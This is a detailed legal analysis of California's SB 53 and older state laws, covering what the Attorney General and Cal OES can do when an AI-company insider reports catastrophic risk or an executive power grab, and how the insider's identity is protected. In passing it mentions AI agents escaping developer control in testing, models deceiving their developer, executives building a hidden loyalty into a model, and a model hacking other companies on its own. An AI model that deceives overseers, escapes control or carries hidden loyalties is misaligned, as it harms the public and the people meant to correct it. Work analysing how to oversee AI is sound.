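Suppose a safety researcher finds that a new model gives expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen. The company runs the tests its framework requires, publishes an honest summary, decides the risk is acceptable and releases the model. The researcher may well be right that this is a catastrophic risk, and the law protects her if she tells the Attorney General. But the company has done everything SB 53 requires, so the Attorney General has no grounds to sue it under the act.

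This is because the act requires little of a framework. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing held days before the bill passed, states that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that honestly follows a weak framework complies with the law, and no state official has to approve the framework first.

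Leaders can also weaken a framework, and because they have 30 days to publish a material change, they can act on it before publishing it. A chief executive could remove the requirement for a second approval on Monday, start a training run on Tuesday and publish the change at the end of the month. Whether he had broken the framework would depend on whether he had the authority to change it. An insider who reports a missing approval should therefore give the date and, if they know it, the version of the framework in force at the time.

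SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, and it defines those narrowly. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, developers have no duty to report a catastrophic risk as such. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his November 2026 suit against OpenAI, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI may not have had to report any of these episodes to Cal OES unless some met another part of the definition, such as the one on deceiving the developer.

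### How much a $1 million fine would hurt

A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could count as a large frontier developer, one with just over $500 million in revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.002%, equivalent to a $2 fine for someone who earns $100,000 a year.

Investors put even larger sums into the leading companies. The Los Angeles Times linked about $183 billion of California's 2026 AI venture capital to OpenAI and Anthropic. Even spread over a full year, that is about $500 million a day, so the two companies together would raise enough to pay a maximum fine of $1 million roughly every three minutes. Funding isn't revenue, and companies have to spend most of it on computing and staff. But the comparison gives an idea of how little the fine would matter to leaders who thought a violation would help them win the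 race or keep control of their company.

The total penalty therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations, and the act doesn't define what counts as one. A large developer on the default schedule owes Cal OES four internal-use summaries a year, so sending none looks like four violations, with penalties of up to $4 million. Counting is much harder if the framework requires two officers to approve every training run and the chief executive bypasses the second officer on 12 runs. The Attorney General would ask for 12 penalties, the company would call it a single decision to ignore one rule, and the maximum penalty would differ by $11 million. A false statement that a company posts once and repeats in 50 sales presentations raises the same problem. So does a document that is 100 days late, because the act has no clause making each day a separate violation.

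One episode could also break several rules. A company that hid a critical safety incident might have failed to report it, departed from the response plan in its framework and made a false statement about its compliance. Those three violations could bring the total to $3 million. The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally helps the Attorney General with these arguments, but the company could answer that a court shouldn't multiply penalties without clearer language from the Legislature. It would still take 500 maximum fines to reach 1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, compared with about five at a company just over the revenue threshold.

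Business groups made the opposite complaint. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The final text gives companies no such period, but the fine must depend on how severe the violation is, so a court would have little reason to impose the maximum for a missing date on a form. The objection is reasonable for minor mistakes but has little bearing on a company whose leaders have deliberately deceived the state.

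SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The committee called SB 53's enforcement "much more lenient".

A suit could hurt a company in other ways. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's guide, mentions the loss of goodwill among people who use AI. Hospitals and government agencies might well stop buying from a developer that the state had accused of lying about safety. The suit would also let the Attorney General demand documents and sworn testimony, as in any civil case. This could matter more than the fine to an insider who has described a scheme but can't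 prove it. But the Attorney General needs a plausible violation before he can sue under SB 53.

### Powers that SB 53 doesn't contain

SB 53 has no clause that would let the Attorney General or Cal OES:

- order a developer to halt training, delay a release or withdraw a model;
- seize a model, its weights or the computers it runs on;
- enter a company's premises or inspect its systems and logs;
- remove or suspend an officer or director;
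- grant, refuse or revoke a licence to develop AI.

The act doesn't give the state a way to see what a company has blacked out of its published framework. The company must keep the full version, but no clause requires it to hand that version over. The act provides for injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation.

These gaps are probably deliberate, since Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, addressed some of them. It would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. It would also have entitled him to unredacted copies of companies' records.

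SB 53 overrides any city, county or other local law adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for example, couldn't give itself the power to halt a training run at OpenAI.

The powers missing from SB 53 matter most when a report describes a leadership power grab that is still under way. A penalty suit addresses a past violation and could take years. Meanwhile, nothing in SB 53 would stop an executive from using a secretly loyal model or giving himself more access to it.

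Section 5(c) of SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies, so state offices can still use powers they have under other laws, even where SB 53 doesn't grant them. The cover of the Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, for example, lists the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law as grounds, and an injunction and penalties as the relief sought. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. Private groups have also used the Unfair Competition Law to try to restrain five AI companies, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

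### The reasons for this design, and the objection to it

SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify", which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047. Ziosi and colleagues explain that AI changes so fast that regulating early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. In the meantime, the companies manage the risks and the state checks their claims.

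On this view, it would be premature to give Cal OES the power to halt a training run. The agency would need to judge when a model was too dangerous to continue, and the people who understand that best mostly work for the developers. A wrong decision could have serious consequences. There is also a practical argument for sending emergencies to other authorities. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. According to the committee's analysis, such authorities can respond in ways Cal OES may not be able to.

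Anthropic supported the bill on similar grounds. It told the committee that disclosure was better than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and that without a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic also wrote that it already followed many of the practices in the bill, so the company may have had little to lose by supporting it.

The Institute for Law & AI objects that the consequences of a report are unclear, because Cal OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. As a reading of SB 53, this is hard to dispute. The act provides for covered employees to report dangers that break no rule, but the only specific things it has the Attorney General do with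 those reports are pass them on or include them in his annual report. This is in some tension with the Legislature's own findings, which describe incident reporting as a way for government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively".

Defenders can fairly reply that a report may be useful even if nobody can act on it immediately. Ten similar warnings from three companies might persuade legislators to pass a stronger law, or lead the Attorney General to a violation that none of the employees had recognised. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a first step and want California to get better at evaluating models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

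That reply is much less convincing when the report accuses a company's leaders. Evidence for a future law does little to stop a takeover already under way, and trusting the company to manage the risk means trusting the people the insider has accused. If the chief executive wrote the framework, approves exceptions to it and signs off on the summaries for Cal OES, the employee's report may be the only account the state receives that the chief executive didn't control.

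## Powers the Attorney General holds under other California law

California's Attorney General can investigate and sue an AI company under laws much older than SB 53, some of which give him powers that SB 53 does not. He can demand documents on suspicion alone, ask a judge to forbid a practice before it causes harm, and prosecute executives who commit crimes. If a charity controls the company, he can also sue to protect the charity's interest in it. If the company resists any of these steps, a court decides.

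### Investigative subpoenas

Public.Law's *Government Code section 11180* lists what the head of a state department may investigate, starting with all matters under the department's jurisdiction. The Attorney General heads the Department of Justice, so for him this includes consumer protection, charities and crime. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11181* lets him subpoena documents, objects and testimony, and require written answers to questions.

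The Attorney General can compel evidence without a formal complaint or probable cause, the standard for a search warrant. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that he doesn't have to file charges or open a formal proceeding first. The court compared the power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated" or to assure itself that nobody is breaking it. An insider's letter would be more than enough, even if the writer couldn't say which law the company had broken. District attorneys, by contrast, can use these powers to investigate unfair competition only when they reasonably believe that someone has engaged in it, according to a legal opinion from the California Department of Justice.

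If a company objects to a demand, the court considers whether the Attorney General has authority over the subject, whether the demand is definite enough and whether the information is reasonably relevant. An insider can help him meet this test by identifying specific records to request. A company would find it much harder to resist a request for one model's approval records and access logs from one week in March than a request for everything it holds on AI safety, which would likely lead to a long argument about scope. Probably only someone inside the company knows which model and which week to ask about.

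If the company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the Attorney General can't enforce it himself and must ask a superior court for an order, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 11187*. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt of court. *Brovelli* shows that enforcement can be both severe and slow. The Attorney General was investigating makers of concrete blocks, and one of them, Rocklite, ignored his subpoena of 14 December 1960. A trial judge fined the company $500 and ordered four of its officers to jail until it produced the documents. In August 1961, the California Supreme Court annulled the contempt order because the state had left out a required notice telling the employees who received its papers that they were accepting them on the company's behalf. The state would have had to start again more than eight months after the subpoena.

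Neither a corporation nor the person who keeps its records can withhold them on the grounds that they are incriminating. An executive can still refuse to testify about his own possible crimes, and the company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. A subpoena is therefore much more useful for learning what somebody did to a model than for learning why they did it.

Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His later complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little beyond public information. The director of Cal OES might claim the same investigative powers, since the code gives them to the head of "each department", but a company could dispute whether Cal OES counts as a department because it is part of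 the governor's office.

### The Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Each of the three adjectives, which lawyers call prongs, is a separate ground for a suit. A judge decides the case without a jury.

Under the unlawful prong, the Attorney General can sue over a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition. Under SB 53, he can seek only a fine, and the act reserves injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) for covered employees who face retaliation. If he can plead a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful business practice, he can also ask for an injunction.

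The Attorney General can probably use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over a violation of SB 53. A plaintiff may not use that law to get around a legal bar on a suit, but ZwillGen's *How Safe Is the Harbor*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the other statute must actually bar the suit, not merely fail to authorize it. SB 53 has no such bar, and its section 5(c) preserves existing remedies. *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) also supports such a suit. In that case, the California Supreme Court let customers base an unfair-competition claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the part that let them sue for damages, partly because Congress had preserved consistent state laws.

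Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalty, but district attorneys and people who have lost money can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. A company would object that the Attorney General's reading would therefore let many others enforce an act that legislators entrusted to him. The objection is reasonable against a district attorney's suit but weak when the Attorney General himself is suing. No court is known to have decided the point.

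If the Attorney General is right, he could also act against the smaller frontier developers that SB 53 doesn't fine. The order would still address only the violation. A judge who found that a chief executive had skipped a second approval would probably order the company to get it, and might well leave the model running.

The unfair prong is more useful when an employee reports a danger that breaks no rule. In *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a mobile phone company accused of selling phones below cost might have acted unfairly even if it lacked the harmful purpose needed to violate the statute on below-cost sales. Courts still disagree about the test for unfairness outside disputes between competitors. Some weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, while others require a link to a policy that legislators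 have declared. The Attorney General could cite SB 53's finding that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", although a finding carries less legal weight than a requirement.

*California*, a chapter in a legal reference work, describes fraudulent practices as those likely to deceive members of the public. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the deception. This prong fits the first of the three invented cases, the hidden loyalty, because the company would be deceiving its customers. It fits the third case poorly, because executives who conceal a model's abilities from their own board haven't necessarily misled the public.

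The remedies go beyond fines. Counsel Stack's *California § 17203* (2026) reproduces the section that lets courts issue injunctions against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. Because this includes proposed conduct, the Attorney General can act on a plan. A judge can also appoint a receiver, a neutral person who takes charge of property or a business, if that is necessary to stop the practice. Courts use receivers sparingly, and one who took over a working AI company would need expert staff almost immediately.

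Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations, as it does under SB 53. In *People ex rel. Flippo v. Silva* (2017), a case about two falsified mortgage applications, the trial court apparently counted each day the sales were pending as a violation and arrived at a total penalty of $21,500. In 2022, an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in the Attorney General's suit over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication. A company that sold a secretly loyal model to 10,000 businesses could owe $25 million if a judge counted every sale as a violation and imposed the maximum.

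The civil penalties for breaking an injunction are small. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17535.5* sets a penalty of up to $6,000 a day for intentionally disobeying an order under the state's false-advertising law, and section 17207 does the same for unfair competition. At the maximum rate, that is about $2.2 million a year. Executives have more reason to fear contempt, because a judge can jail someone who disobeys.

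### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a condition, such as a polluted river or a blocked road, that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The Attorney General must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, a test the California Supreme Court applied to a street gang in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997). Interference is unreasonable, roughly, if the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. A judge can then order abatement, which means removing the hazard, often at the defendant's expense, but cannot award the public damages or fine the defendant on this claim.

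What a company knew can decide such a case. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), an appeal court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint hazards from older homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing the danger. An employee who can show that a company's leaders received a warning and went ahead would supply the kind of evidence that is hardest to find from outside.

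Bonta relies on this law against OpenAI. IBTimes UK reported his argument that the potential harm from the company's testing outweighs the value of unsafe tests. The law applies less clearly to a power grab by a company's leaders. A secretly loyal model that runs a power grid threatens the public at large, but one that helps an executive cheat investors probably doesn't. A court can stop a nuisance before it happens, though it will want to see that the harm is likely, not just possible.

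Nuisance suits against whole lines of business can fail completely. In *People v. Purdue Pharma*, county and city prosecutors sued opioid companies under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, and lost every claim at trial. Steptoe's *2023 Annual Overview of California's Unfair Competition Law* gives two reasons: the prosecutors couldn't prove that any particular marketing statement was false or deceptive, and another statute recognised that pain medicine has medical value. An AI company would make similar arguments about the benefits of its models. It would have more trouble using SB 53 as a defence, because Civil Code section 3482 protects only what a statute expressly authorises, and SB 53 doesn't authorise dangerous tests.

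### Criminal prosecution

The state constitution gives the Attorney General supervision over California's district attorneys and requires him to prosecute crimes himself when he thinks a county isn't enforcing the law adequately. Penal Code section 502, the main state computer-crime law, covers people who knowingly get into a computer system without permission and take, alter or use data. The more serious offences carry up to three years in custody and a $10,000 fine. As in any criminal trial, the jury must unanimously find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

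Prosecutors would have a good case under this law against executives who direct a model to hack a rival, especially if an engineer has logs of their instructions. Convicting anyone would be much harder if a model attacked another company on its own, because prosecutors would have to prove that a person acted knowingly. A chief executive who orders a hidden loyalty would argue that he had permission to alter his own company's model. If he bypassed written approval rules, those rules would help prosecutors rebut that defense.

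Prosecutors can sometimes act before a plan succeeds. Two people who agree to commit a crime are guilty of conspiracy once either takes a step towards carrying it out. This could matter to an insider who hears of a planned attack a week before it starts, but it doesn't help with a scheme that would be legal if it succeeded.

In a criminal investigation, the Attorney General's agents can also search an office without warning if a judge finds probable cause and issues a warrant. This lets them take evidence before anyone can delete it. They could copy access logs and possibly model weights. A named employee's sworn, first-hand account may be enough for a warrant, while an anonymous tip usually needs some independent confirmation. The warrant wouldn't shut down a model in a Texas data centre, and criminal charges alone wouldn't remove an executive from his job.

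### Who could remove a company's leaders

Charity law comes closest to giving the Attorney General a say in who runs an AI company. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, a California nonprofit must use its resources for the public interest. The Attorney General is mainly responsible for enforcing that duty. He can inspect a charity's records and ask a court to stop or undo a misuse of its property.

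The Attorney General can also ask a superior court to remove a director of a California charity. Corporations Code section 5223 allows removal for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty to the charity, and the court can also bar the director from re-election for a time. This power covers only board seats, so a chief executive who lost his seat would keep his job until the remaining directors dismissed him.

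The answer changes with the kind of company and the state that chartered it:

| Kind of organisation | What the Attorney General can do | Who could remove its directors |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit charity chartered in California | Supervise its assets and sue to remove directors | A California judge |
| Nonprofit charity chartered elsewhere but active in California | Supervise its charitable assets | Probably whoever has that power under the other state's law |
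| For-profit company controlled by a nonprofit | Press the nonprofit to use its control properly | The nonprofit, if the company's governing documents allow it |
| Ordinary or public-benefit corporation chartered elsewhere, with no controlling charity | Use general laws such as the Unfair Competition Law | Usually shareholders, or a court in that state |

Courts normally decide a corporation's internal affairs, including who sits on its board, under the law of the state that chartered it. OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is chartered in Delaware. A California judge could probably order the foundation to protect charitable assets in California but might well leave the removal of its directors to Delaware law.

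The Attorney General still has an indirect route when a nonprofit controls the company. The foundation can replace the directors of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive. If an insider showed that a chief executive was using the company for his own benefit, the Attorney General could argue that the foundation's directors were failing in their duty by leaving him in place. This route works badly when the same people sit on both boards. In a letter published by the Economic Security Project, a coalition asked Bonta to evaluate whether the foundation's governance protected against conflicts of interest and provided independent oversight of its assets.

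Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation chartered in Delaware. This kind of corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, not a charity. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake, generally 2%, sue over how the directors balance profit and that purpose, but it doesn't give California's Attorney General the same right.

Bonta may not need to remove anyone, because the Unfair Competition Law applies to "any person" and a judge could order a named executive not to approve training runs alone or use an account with access to model weights. Bonta's suit names only OpenAI's two organisations and unidentified defendants. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's Attorney General, suing under Florida law in June 2026, named chief executive Sam Altman personally.

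### Emergency powers

Cal OES has no power of its own to close a company or seize its computers. Its director coordinates the state's response in a crisis, but the governor holds the power to give orders to private businesses.

Under the California Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when people and property face disaster or extreme peril that local authorities probably cannot control alone. The act lists cyberterrorism as an example. The governor can then issue orders with the force of law and commandeer private property, for which the state must pay reasonable value. Disobeying an order is a misdemeanour.

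Emergency powers can bind private companies. An emergency proclamation triggers limits on price increases for housing, fuel, food and other essentials, according to the California Department of Justice's *Consumer Protection*. Newsom's stay-at-home order of March 2020 closed a large part of the state's economy. If a model were attacking hospitals, a governor could plausibly order its developer to disconnect it. No governor is known to have tried this, and the company could challenge the order in court. Jefferson Public Radio reported in 2026 that Newsom was promoting a "kill switch" for dangerous AI releases, which suggests he did not think existing powers were enough.

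An insider's warning about a power grab by a company's leaders would rarely justify a proclamation, because a secret plan inside one company doesn't look like a disaster. By the time it did, the leaders might already have what they wanted. Many of the computers would also be in other states.

### Asking a court to stop a model

Neither the Attorney General nor Cal OES can issue an order that halts an AI model or removes the executives who control it. But a judge may be able to restrain the company at the Attorney General's request, sometimes within days.

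The Attorney General's fastest option is a temporary restraining order, which keeps matters as they are until the judge can hold a fuller hearing, normally within 15 days, or 22 with good cause. The judge can then issue a preliminary injunction that lasts until trial. To get a temporary order without the judge first hearing from the company, the Attorney General must show by sworn evidence that great or irreparable harm would occur before the company could be heard. He must also tell the company about the application or give the judge a good reason for not doing so. A real risk that executives would delete logs might be such a reason.

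The judge also considers how likely the Attorney General is to win at trial and whether waiting would hurt the public more than an order would hurt the company. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a law specifically provides for an injunction and the government will probably win, courts should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the two harms. SB 53 doesn't provide for an injunction at the Attorney General's request, but the Unfair Competition Law does, so whether he gets the presumption could depend on which law he sues under.

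The Attorney General has used this approach against large technology companies. In August 2020, before any trial, a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors. Xavier Becerra, then Attorney General and now governor-elect, had requested the order with three city attorneys. An appeal court upheld it that October but had let the companies continue their practice during the appeal, and in November voters passed an initiative that exempted them.

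An AI company would tell the judge that a pause would cost it millions of dollars a day and cut off customers who rely on its models. A narrow request would therefore have a better chance than a demand for a full shutdown. The Attorney General might seek an order that delays one release, preserves one set of logs or blocks one executive's access. Phrasing the order as a ban would help, because an appeal normally leaves a ban in force but suspends an order that requires a company to take new steps, such as retraining a model.

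Sworn evidence is likely to be the hardest part to obtain. An anonymous report can start an investigation, but a judge will usually want a sworn statement from someone with first-hand knowledge of what the company is about to do. The Attorney General may have to ask the insider to sign that statement unless subpoenaed documents prove the company's plans in time.

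## Who can see an insider's report and the name behind it

Members of the public can't obtain a covered employee's report through a records request, but a wide range of officials can lawfully read it. SB 53 has no general rule requiring the state to keep the employee's name secret. The Attorney General must initially keep a hotline caller's name confidential, and in a lawsuit the state can ask a judge to let it withhold an informer's identity. Even if the state withholds the name, a company may be able to work out who wrote a report from its contents.

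### The people who may read it

Suppose the safety engineer who believes that her company lost control of a model, and that executives concealed it, sends the Attorney General a signed letter. The staff who open the letter will read it, and the lawyers and special agents who might investigate probably will too. SB 53 doesn't limit how many people in the office may see it, though it does require Cal OES to restrict access to companies' internal-use summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know the information". The Attorney General could adopt the same rule for employees' letters as office policy, but the act doesn't require it.

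| Reader | When they could see the letter | Limits on what they do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The Attorney General's staff | On arrival | None specific to the name, unless it came through the hotline |
| Cal OES and other state agencies | If the Attorney General sends it | None specific to the name |
| Legislators, the governor and federal officials | If either office sends it | Their own records and confidentiality rules |
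| A judge | If the state and a company dispute a privilege | Can review it in private |
| The accused company | If a judge orders disclosure or the state uses it as evidence | Any limits the judge sets |
| Journalists and the public | If it comes out in court or an official releases it | None |

### Requests under the Public Records Act

The California Public Records Act lets anyone ask for a state agency's records. The First Amendment Coalition's *CRPA Primer* (2023) says all public records are open unless an exemption applies. Section 22757.13(f) of SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports, critical safety incident reports sent to Cal OES, and companies' internal-use summaries. The exemption doesn't depend on weighing the public interest case by case, so a journalist couldn't get the engineer's letter by arguing that the public urgently needed to know.

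An exemption lets the state withhold a record but doesn't require it to. The Legislature said it created this exemption because the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It didn't cite protecting the employee, so the exemption keeps her name from the public mostly as a side effect.

The exemption for employees' reports applies only to covered employees, but other exemptions can protect reports from other people. If a chief executive's assistant reports a critical safety incident through the Cal OES portal, the exemption for incident reports applies regardless of her job. If she writes to the Attorney General instead, California's *Government Code section 7923.600* exempts "records of complaints to, or investigations conducted by" his office. The section also covers Cal OES, and it applies no matter who complained. Contractors and former employees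 therefore get much the same protection from records requests as covered employees, but much less protection from retaliation.

The state can also withhold requested records by claiming the privileges it would use in court, because the act incorporates existing privileges, as the California Attorney General's Office's *Summary of the California Public Records Act 2004* (2004) notes.

Documents that the Attorney General subpoenas from the company may be better protected from disclosure than the letter that led him to them. In a dispute over police records, the California Attorney General argued in *Return to Order to Show Cause* (2023) that Government Code section 11183 requires his department to withhold records it obtains by investigative subpoena. This was his position as a litigant, not a court ruling. If he is right, the department would also have to withhold records that an employee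 hands over in answer to a subpoena, but the section would not cover a letter she sends unprompted.

### Passing the report to other officials

Section 22757.13(e) lets either office send incident reports and reports from covered employees to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The act does not require the offices to send them, although CalMatters reported that legislators and the governor will receive the incident reports.

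Before sending a report, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security. This list omits the employee's confidentiality, but section 22757.14(d)(2) bars the Attorney General from including anything in his annual report that would compromise the "confidentiality of a covered employee". Courts often infer that legislators intended such a difference, so an official who forwarded the engineer's letter with her name on it would probably not violate section 22757.13(e).

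It's fair to argue that exposing a whistleblower is itself a risk to public safety, because other employees will then keep quiet. The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally supports this argument. But an official who has strongly considered the risk can still decide to send the letter.

The simplest safeguard is to remove the insider's name before sharing the report, and nothing in the act prevents this. A legislator can usually judge whether the law needs changing without the name, though an FBI agent may need it to get a search warrant.

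Copies sent to the Legislature or the federal government fall under different disclosure rules. SB 53 exempts reports only from the state's public records act, and the California Legislature's *California Public Records Act* (2004) left the Legislature out of its definition of a state agency. The Legislature has a separate open-records law with its own exemptions. A copy sent to the federal government would come under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and many investigative records, but California can't amend that law. Section 22757.13(e) doesn't require recipients to promise confidentiality, though the sender could ask them to.

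A report is riskier to send to Washington when it accuses a company's leaders of working with federal officials. "The federal government" could include the agency where those officials work, so a copy might reach the people the engineer has accused. She could name the offices that shouldn't receive her letter and explain why. The Attorney General wouldn't have to follow her wishes, but he would know about the risk.

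The section doesn't list the accused company, the press or other states' attorneys general as recipients. It lets both offices forward an employee's accusation but doesn't authorise either to forward internal-use summaries. The duty to consider the four risks applies to a report from an employee who isn't covered only if the report describes a critical safety incident.

### How far the hotline protects a caller

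Labor Code section 1102.7, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the Attorney General, or the agency that receives a referred call, to "hold in confidence" what a hotline caller discloses during the initial review, including the identities of the caller and the employer. The rule protects every caller, covered or not. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff described this rule to legislators in an analysis for a hearing on 8 April 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's statement that the channels to the Attorney General and Cal OES have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality is therefore too broad.

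But the protection lasts only through the "initial review", which section 1102.7 doesn't define. The section also sets no rule for what happens to the name afterwards and no penalty for an official who reveals it. The review could arguably end as soon as an agency decides to investigate, which is when the company would most want to know who called. The institute is therefore wrong about the first stage of a hotline call but largely right about the later stages and about letters sent to the Attorney General.

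The statute's wording also covers only calls. In November 2026, Bonta's office encouraged anyone with information about the OpenAI case to contact it through a page on its website, the Los Angeles Times reported. An employee who used that page could argue that it is part of the same service, but a telephone call fits the wording much better. She could call first and ask how to send a written account confidentially.

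Cal OES offers more confidentiality than SB 53 requires. It tells members of the public and developers that they can "confidentially submit" incident reports through its portal, while the act uses "confidentially" only for internal-use summaries. The website statement is not a statutory duty, but it could matter in court because the privileges that protect informers and official information apply only to information received in confidence. An employee who writes to the Attorney General should say in the letter that she is writing in confidence.

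### How a company can identify the author

Removing an insider's name from a report gives little protection when only a few people know what the report describes. Suppose a chief executive tells five employees at a meeting to build a hidden loyalty into a model. A report describing that order leaves the company with five suspects, or two if it also mentions a training file that only two of them opened. The company can check its access logs to see who opened the file, but the Attorney General may be unable to tell how revealing that detail is unless the employee tells him.

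The Institute for Law & AI similarly points out that a company that lets only covered employees use its internal channel narrows the pool of people who could have written a report, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the writer.

An investigation can also expose its source. A subpoena for one week of one model's records shows the company what the state has heard. The Attorney General could ask for six months of records to hide what he is looking for, but the company might then dispute the scope of the request.

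The Attorney General can more easily conceal an insider's tip when he is asking about an incident that is already public. Bonta served his September 2026 subpoena on OpenAI after the hack of Hugging Face, another AI company, became public. If an insider's tip had shaped one of his questions, OpenAI would have had trouble distinguishing that question from those prompted by the news.

Anonymity also has disadvantages for the employee. Officials can't ask follow-up questions if they don't know how to reach her. If the company later fires her, it can claim it didn't know she had reported anything, which makes retaliation harder to prove.

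### What a lawsuit can reveal

If the Attorney General sues, the company can use discovery, the pretrial stage when each side can demand documents, written answers and testimony from the other. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI could use discovery there to request any insiders' reports that bear on the case.

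The state probably couldn't use attorney-client privilege to withhold an insider's report. vLex's *Official-information privilege*, a chapter of a legal reference work, cites *Wood v. Superior Court* (2020) for the rule that public prosecutors technically have no client. Whether what they learn in an investigation stays confidential therefore depends on the privilege for official information. An employee who wants confidential legal advice needs her own lawyer.

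California's *Evidence Code section 1040* defines official information as information that a public employee acquires in confidence on duty and that nobody has officially made public. If a state or federal statute forbids disclosure, the state can refuse outright to disclose it. Otherwise, the judge weighs the need for confidentiality against the need for disclosure "in the interest of justice".

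*Evidence Code section 1041* applies the same two tests to an informer's identity. It covers someone who reports a violation of law in confidence to a law enforcement officer or to an agency that administers or enforces that law. It doesn't cover an employee who reports a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of law. SB 53 protects her from retaliation, but the state might have to rely on the general privilege for official information to withhold her name.

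In most cases, the judge would have to weigh the competing interests. SB 53's exemption from the Public Records Act probably doesn't count as a statute that forbids disclosure, because it only removes a duty to disclose. The hotline rule may count as one during the initial review.

Both privileges belong to the state, and an authorised official has to claim them. If such an official consents to disclosure, the state can no longer ask the judge to weigh the interests in its favour. The engineer therefore depends on the Attorney General being willing to protect her, even if he would rather call her as a witness. When weighing the interests, the judge can't consider the state's wish to win the case. Under a special California procedure for these privileges, a judge who can't otherwise decide may examine the disputed material in private.

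The privilege can cover a letter's contents as well as its signature. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Hobbs* (1994) that a statement is itself privileged if its contents would tend to identify the informer, and the California Court of Appeal quoted that rule in *People v. Douglas* (2019). An account of a meeting with five employees might well be privileged for this reason. A judge might give the company a redacted version, or let only the company's outside lawyers read the full one.

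Whether the engineer's name comes out depends largely on how the state uses her report. If her letter led investigators to documents that prove the case, a judge has little reason to reveal who wrote it. If the Attorney General needs her sworn statement to get an injunction, the company will almost certainly learn her name.

A criminal defendant has a stronger claim to know who the insider is. The Alameda County District Attorney's *Motion to Disclose Informant's Identity* explains that a judge may order disclosure if a confidential informant is a material witness for the defence, and that prosecutors then usually drop the charges. That guidance concerns informants who might be killed if their names came out. Prosecutors might be less willing to drop a case against a chief executive to keep an engineer's name secret.

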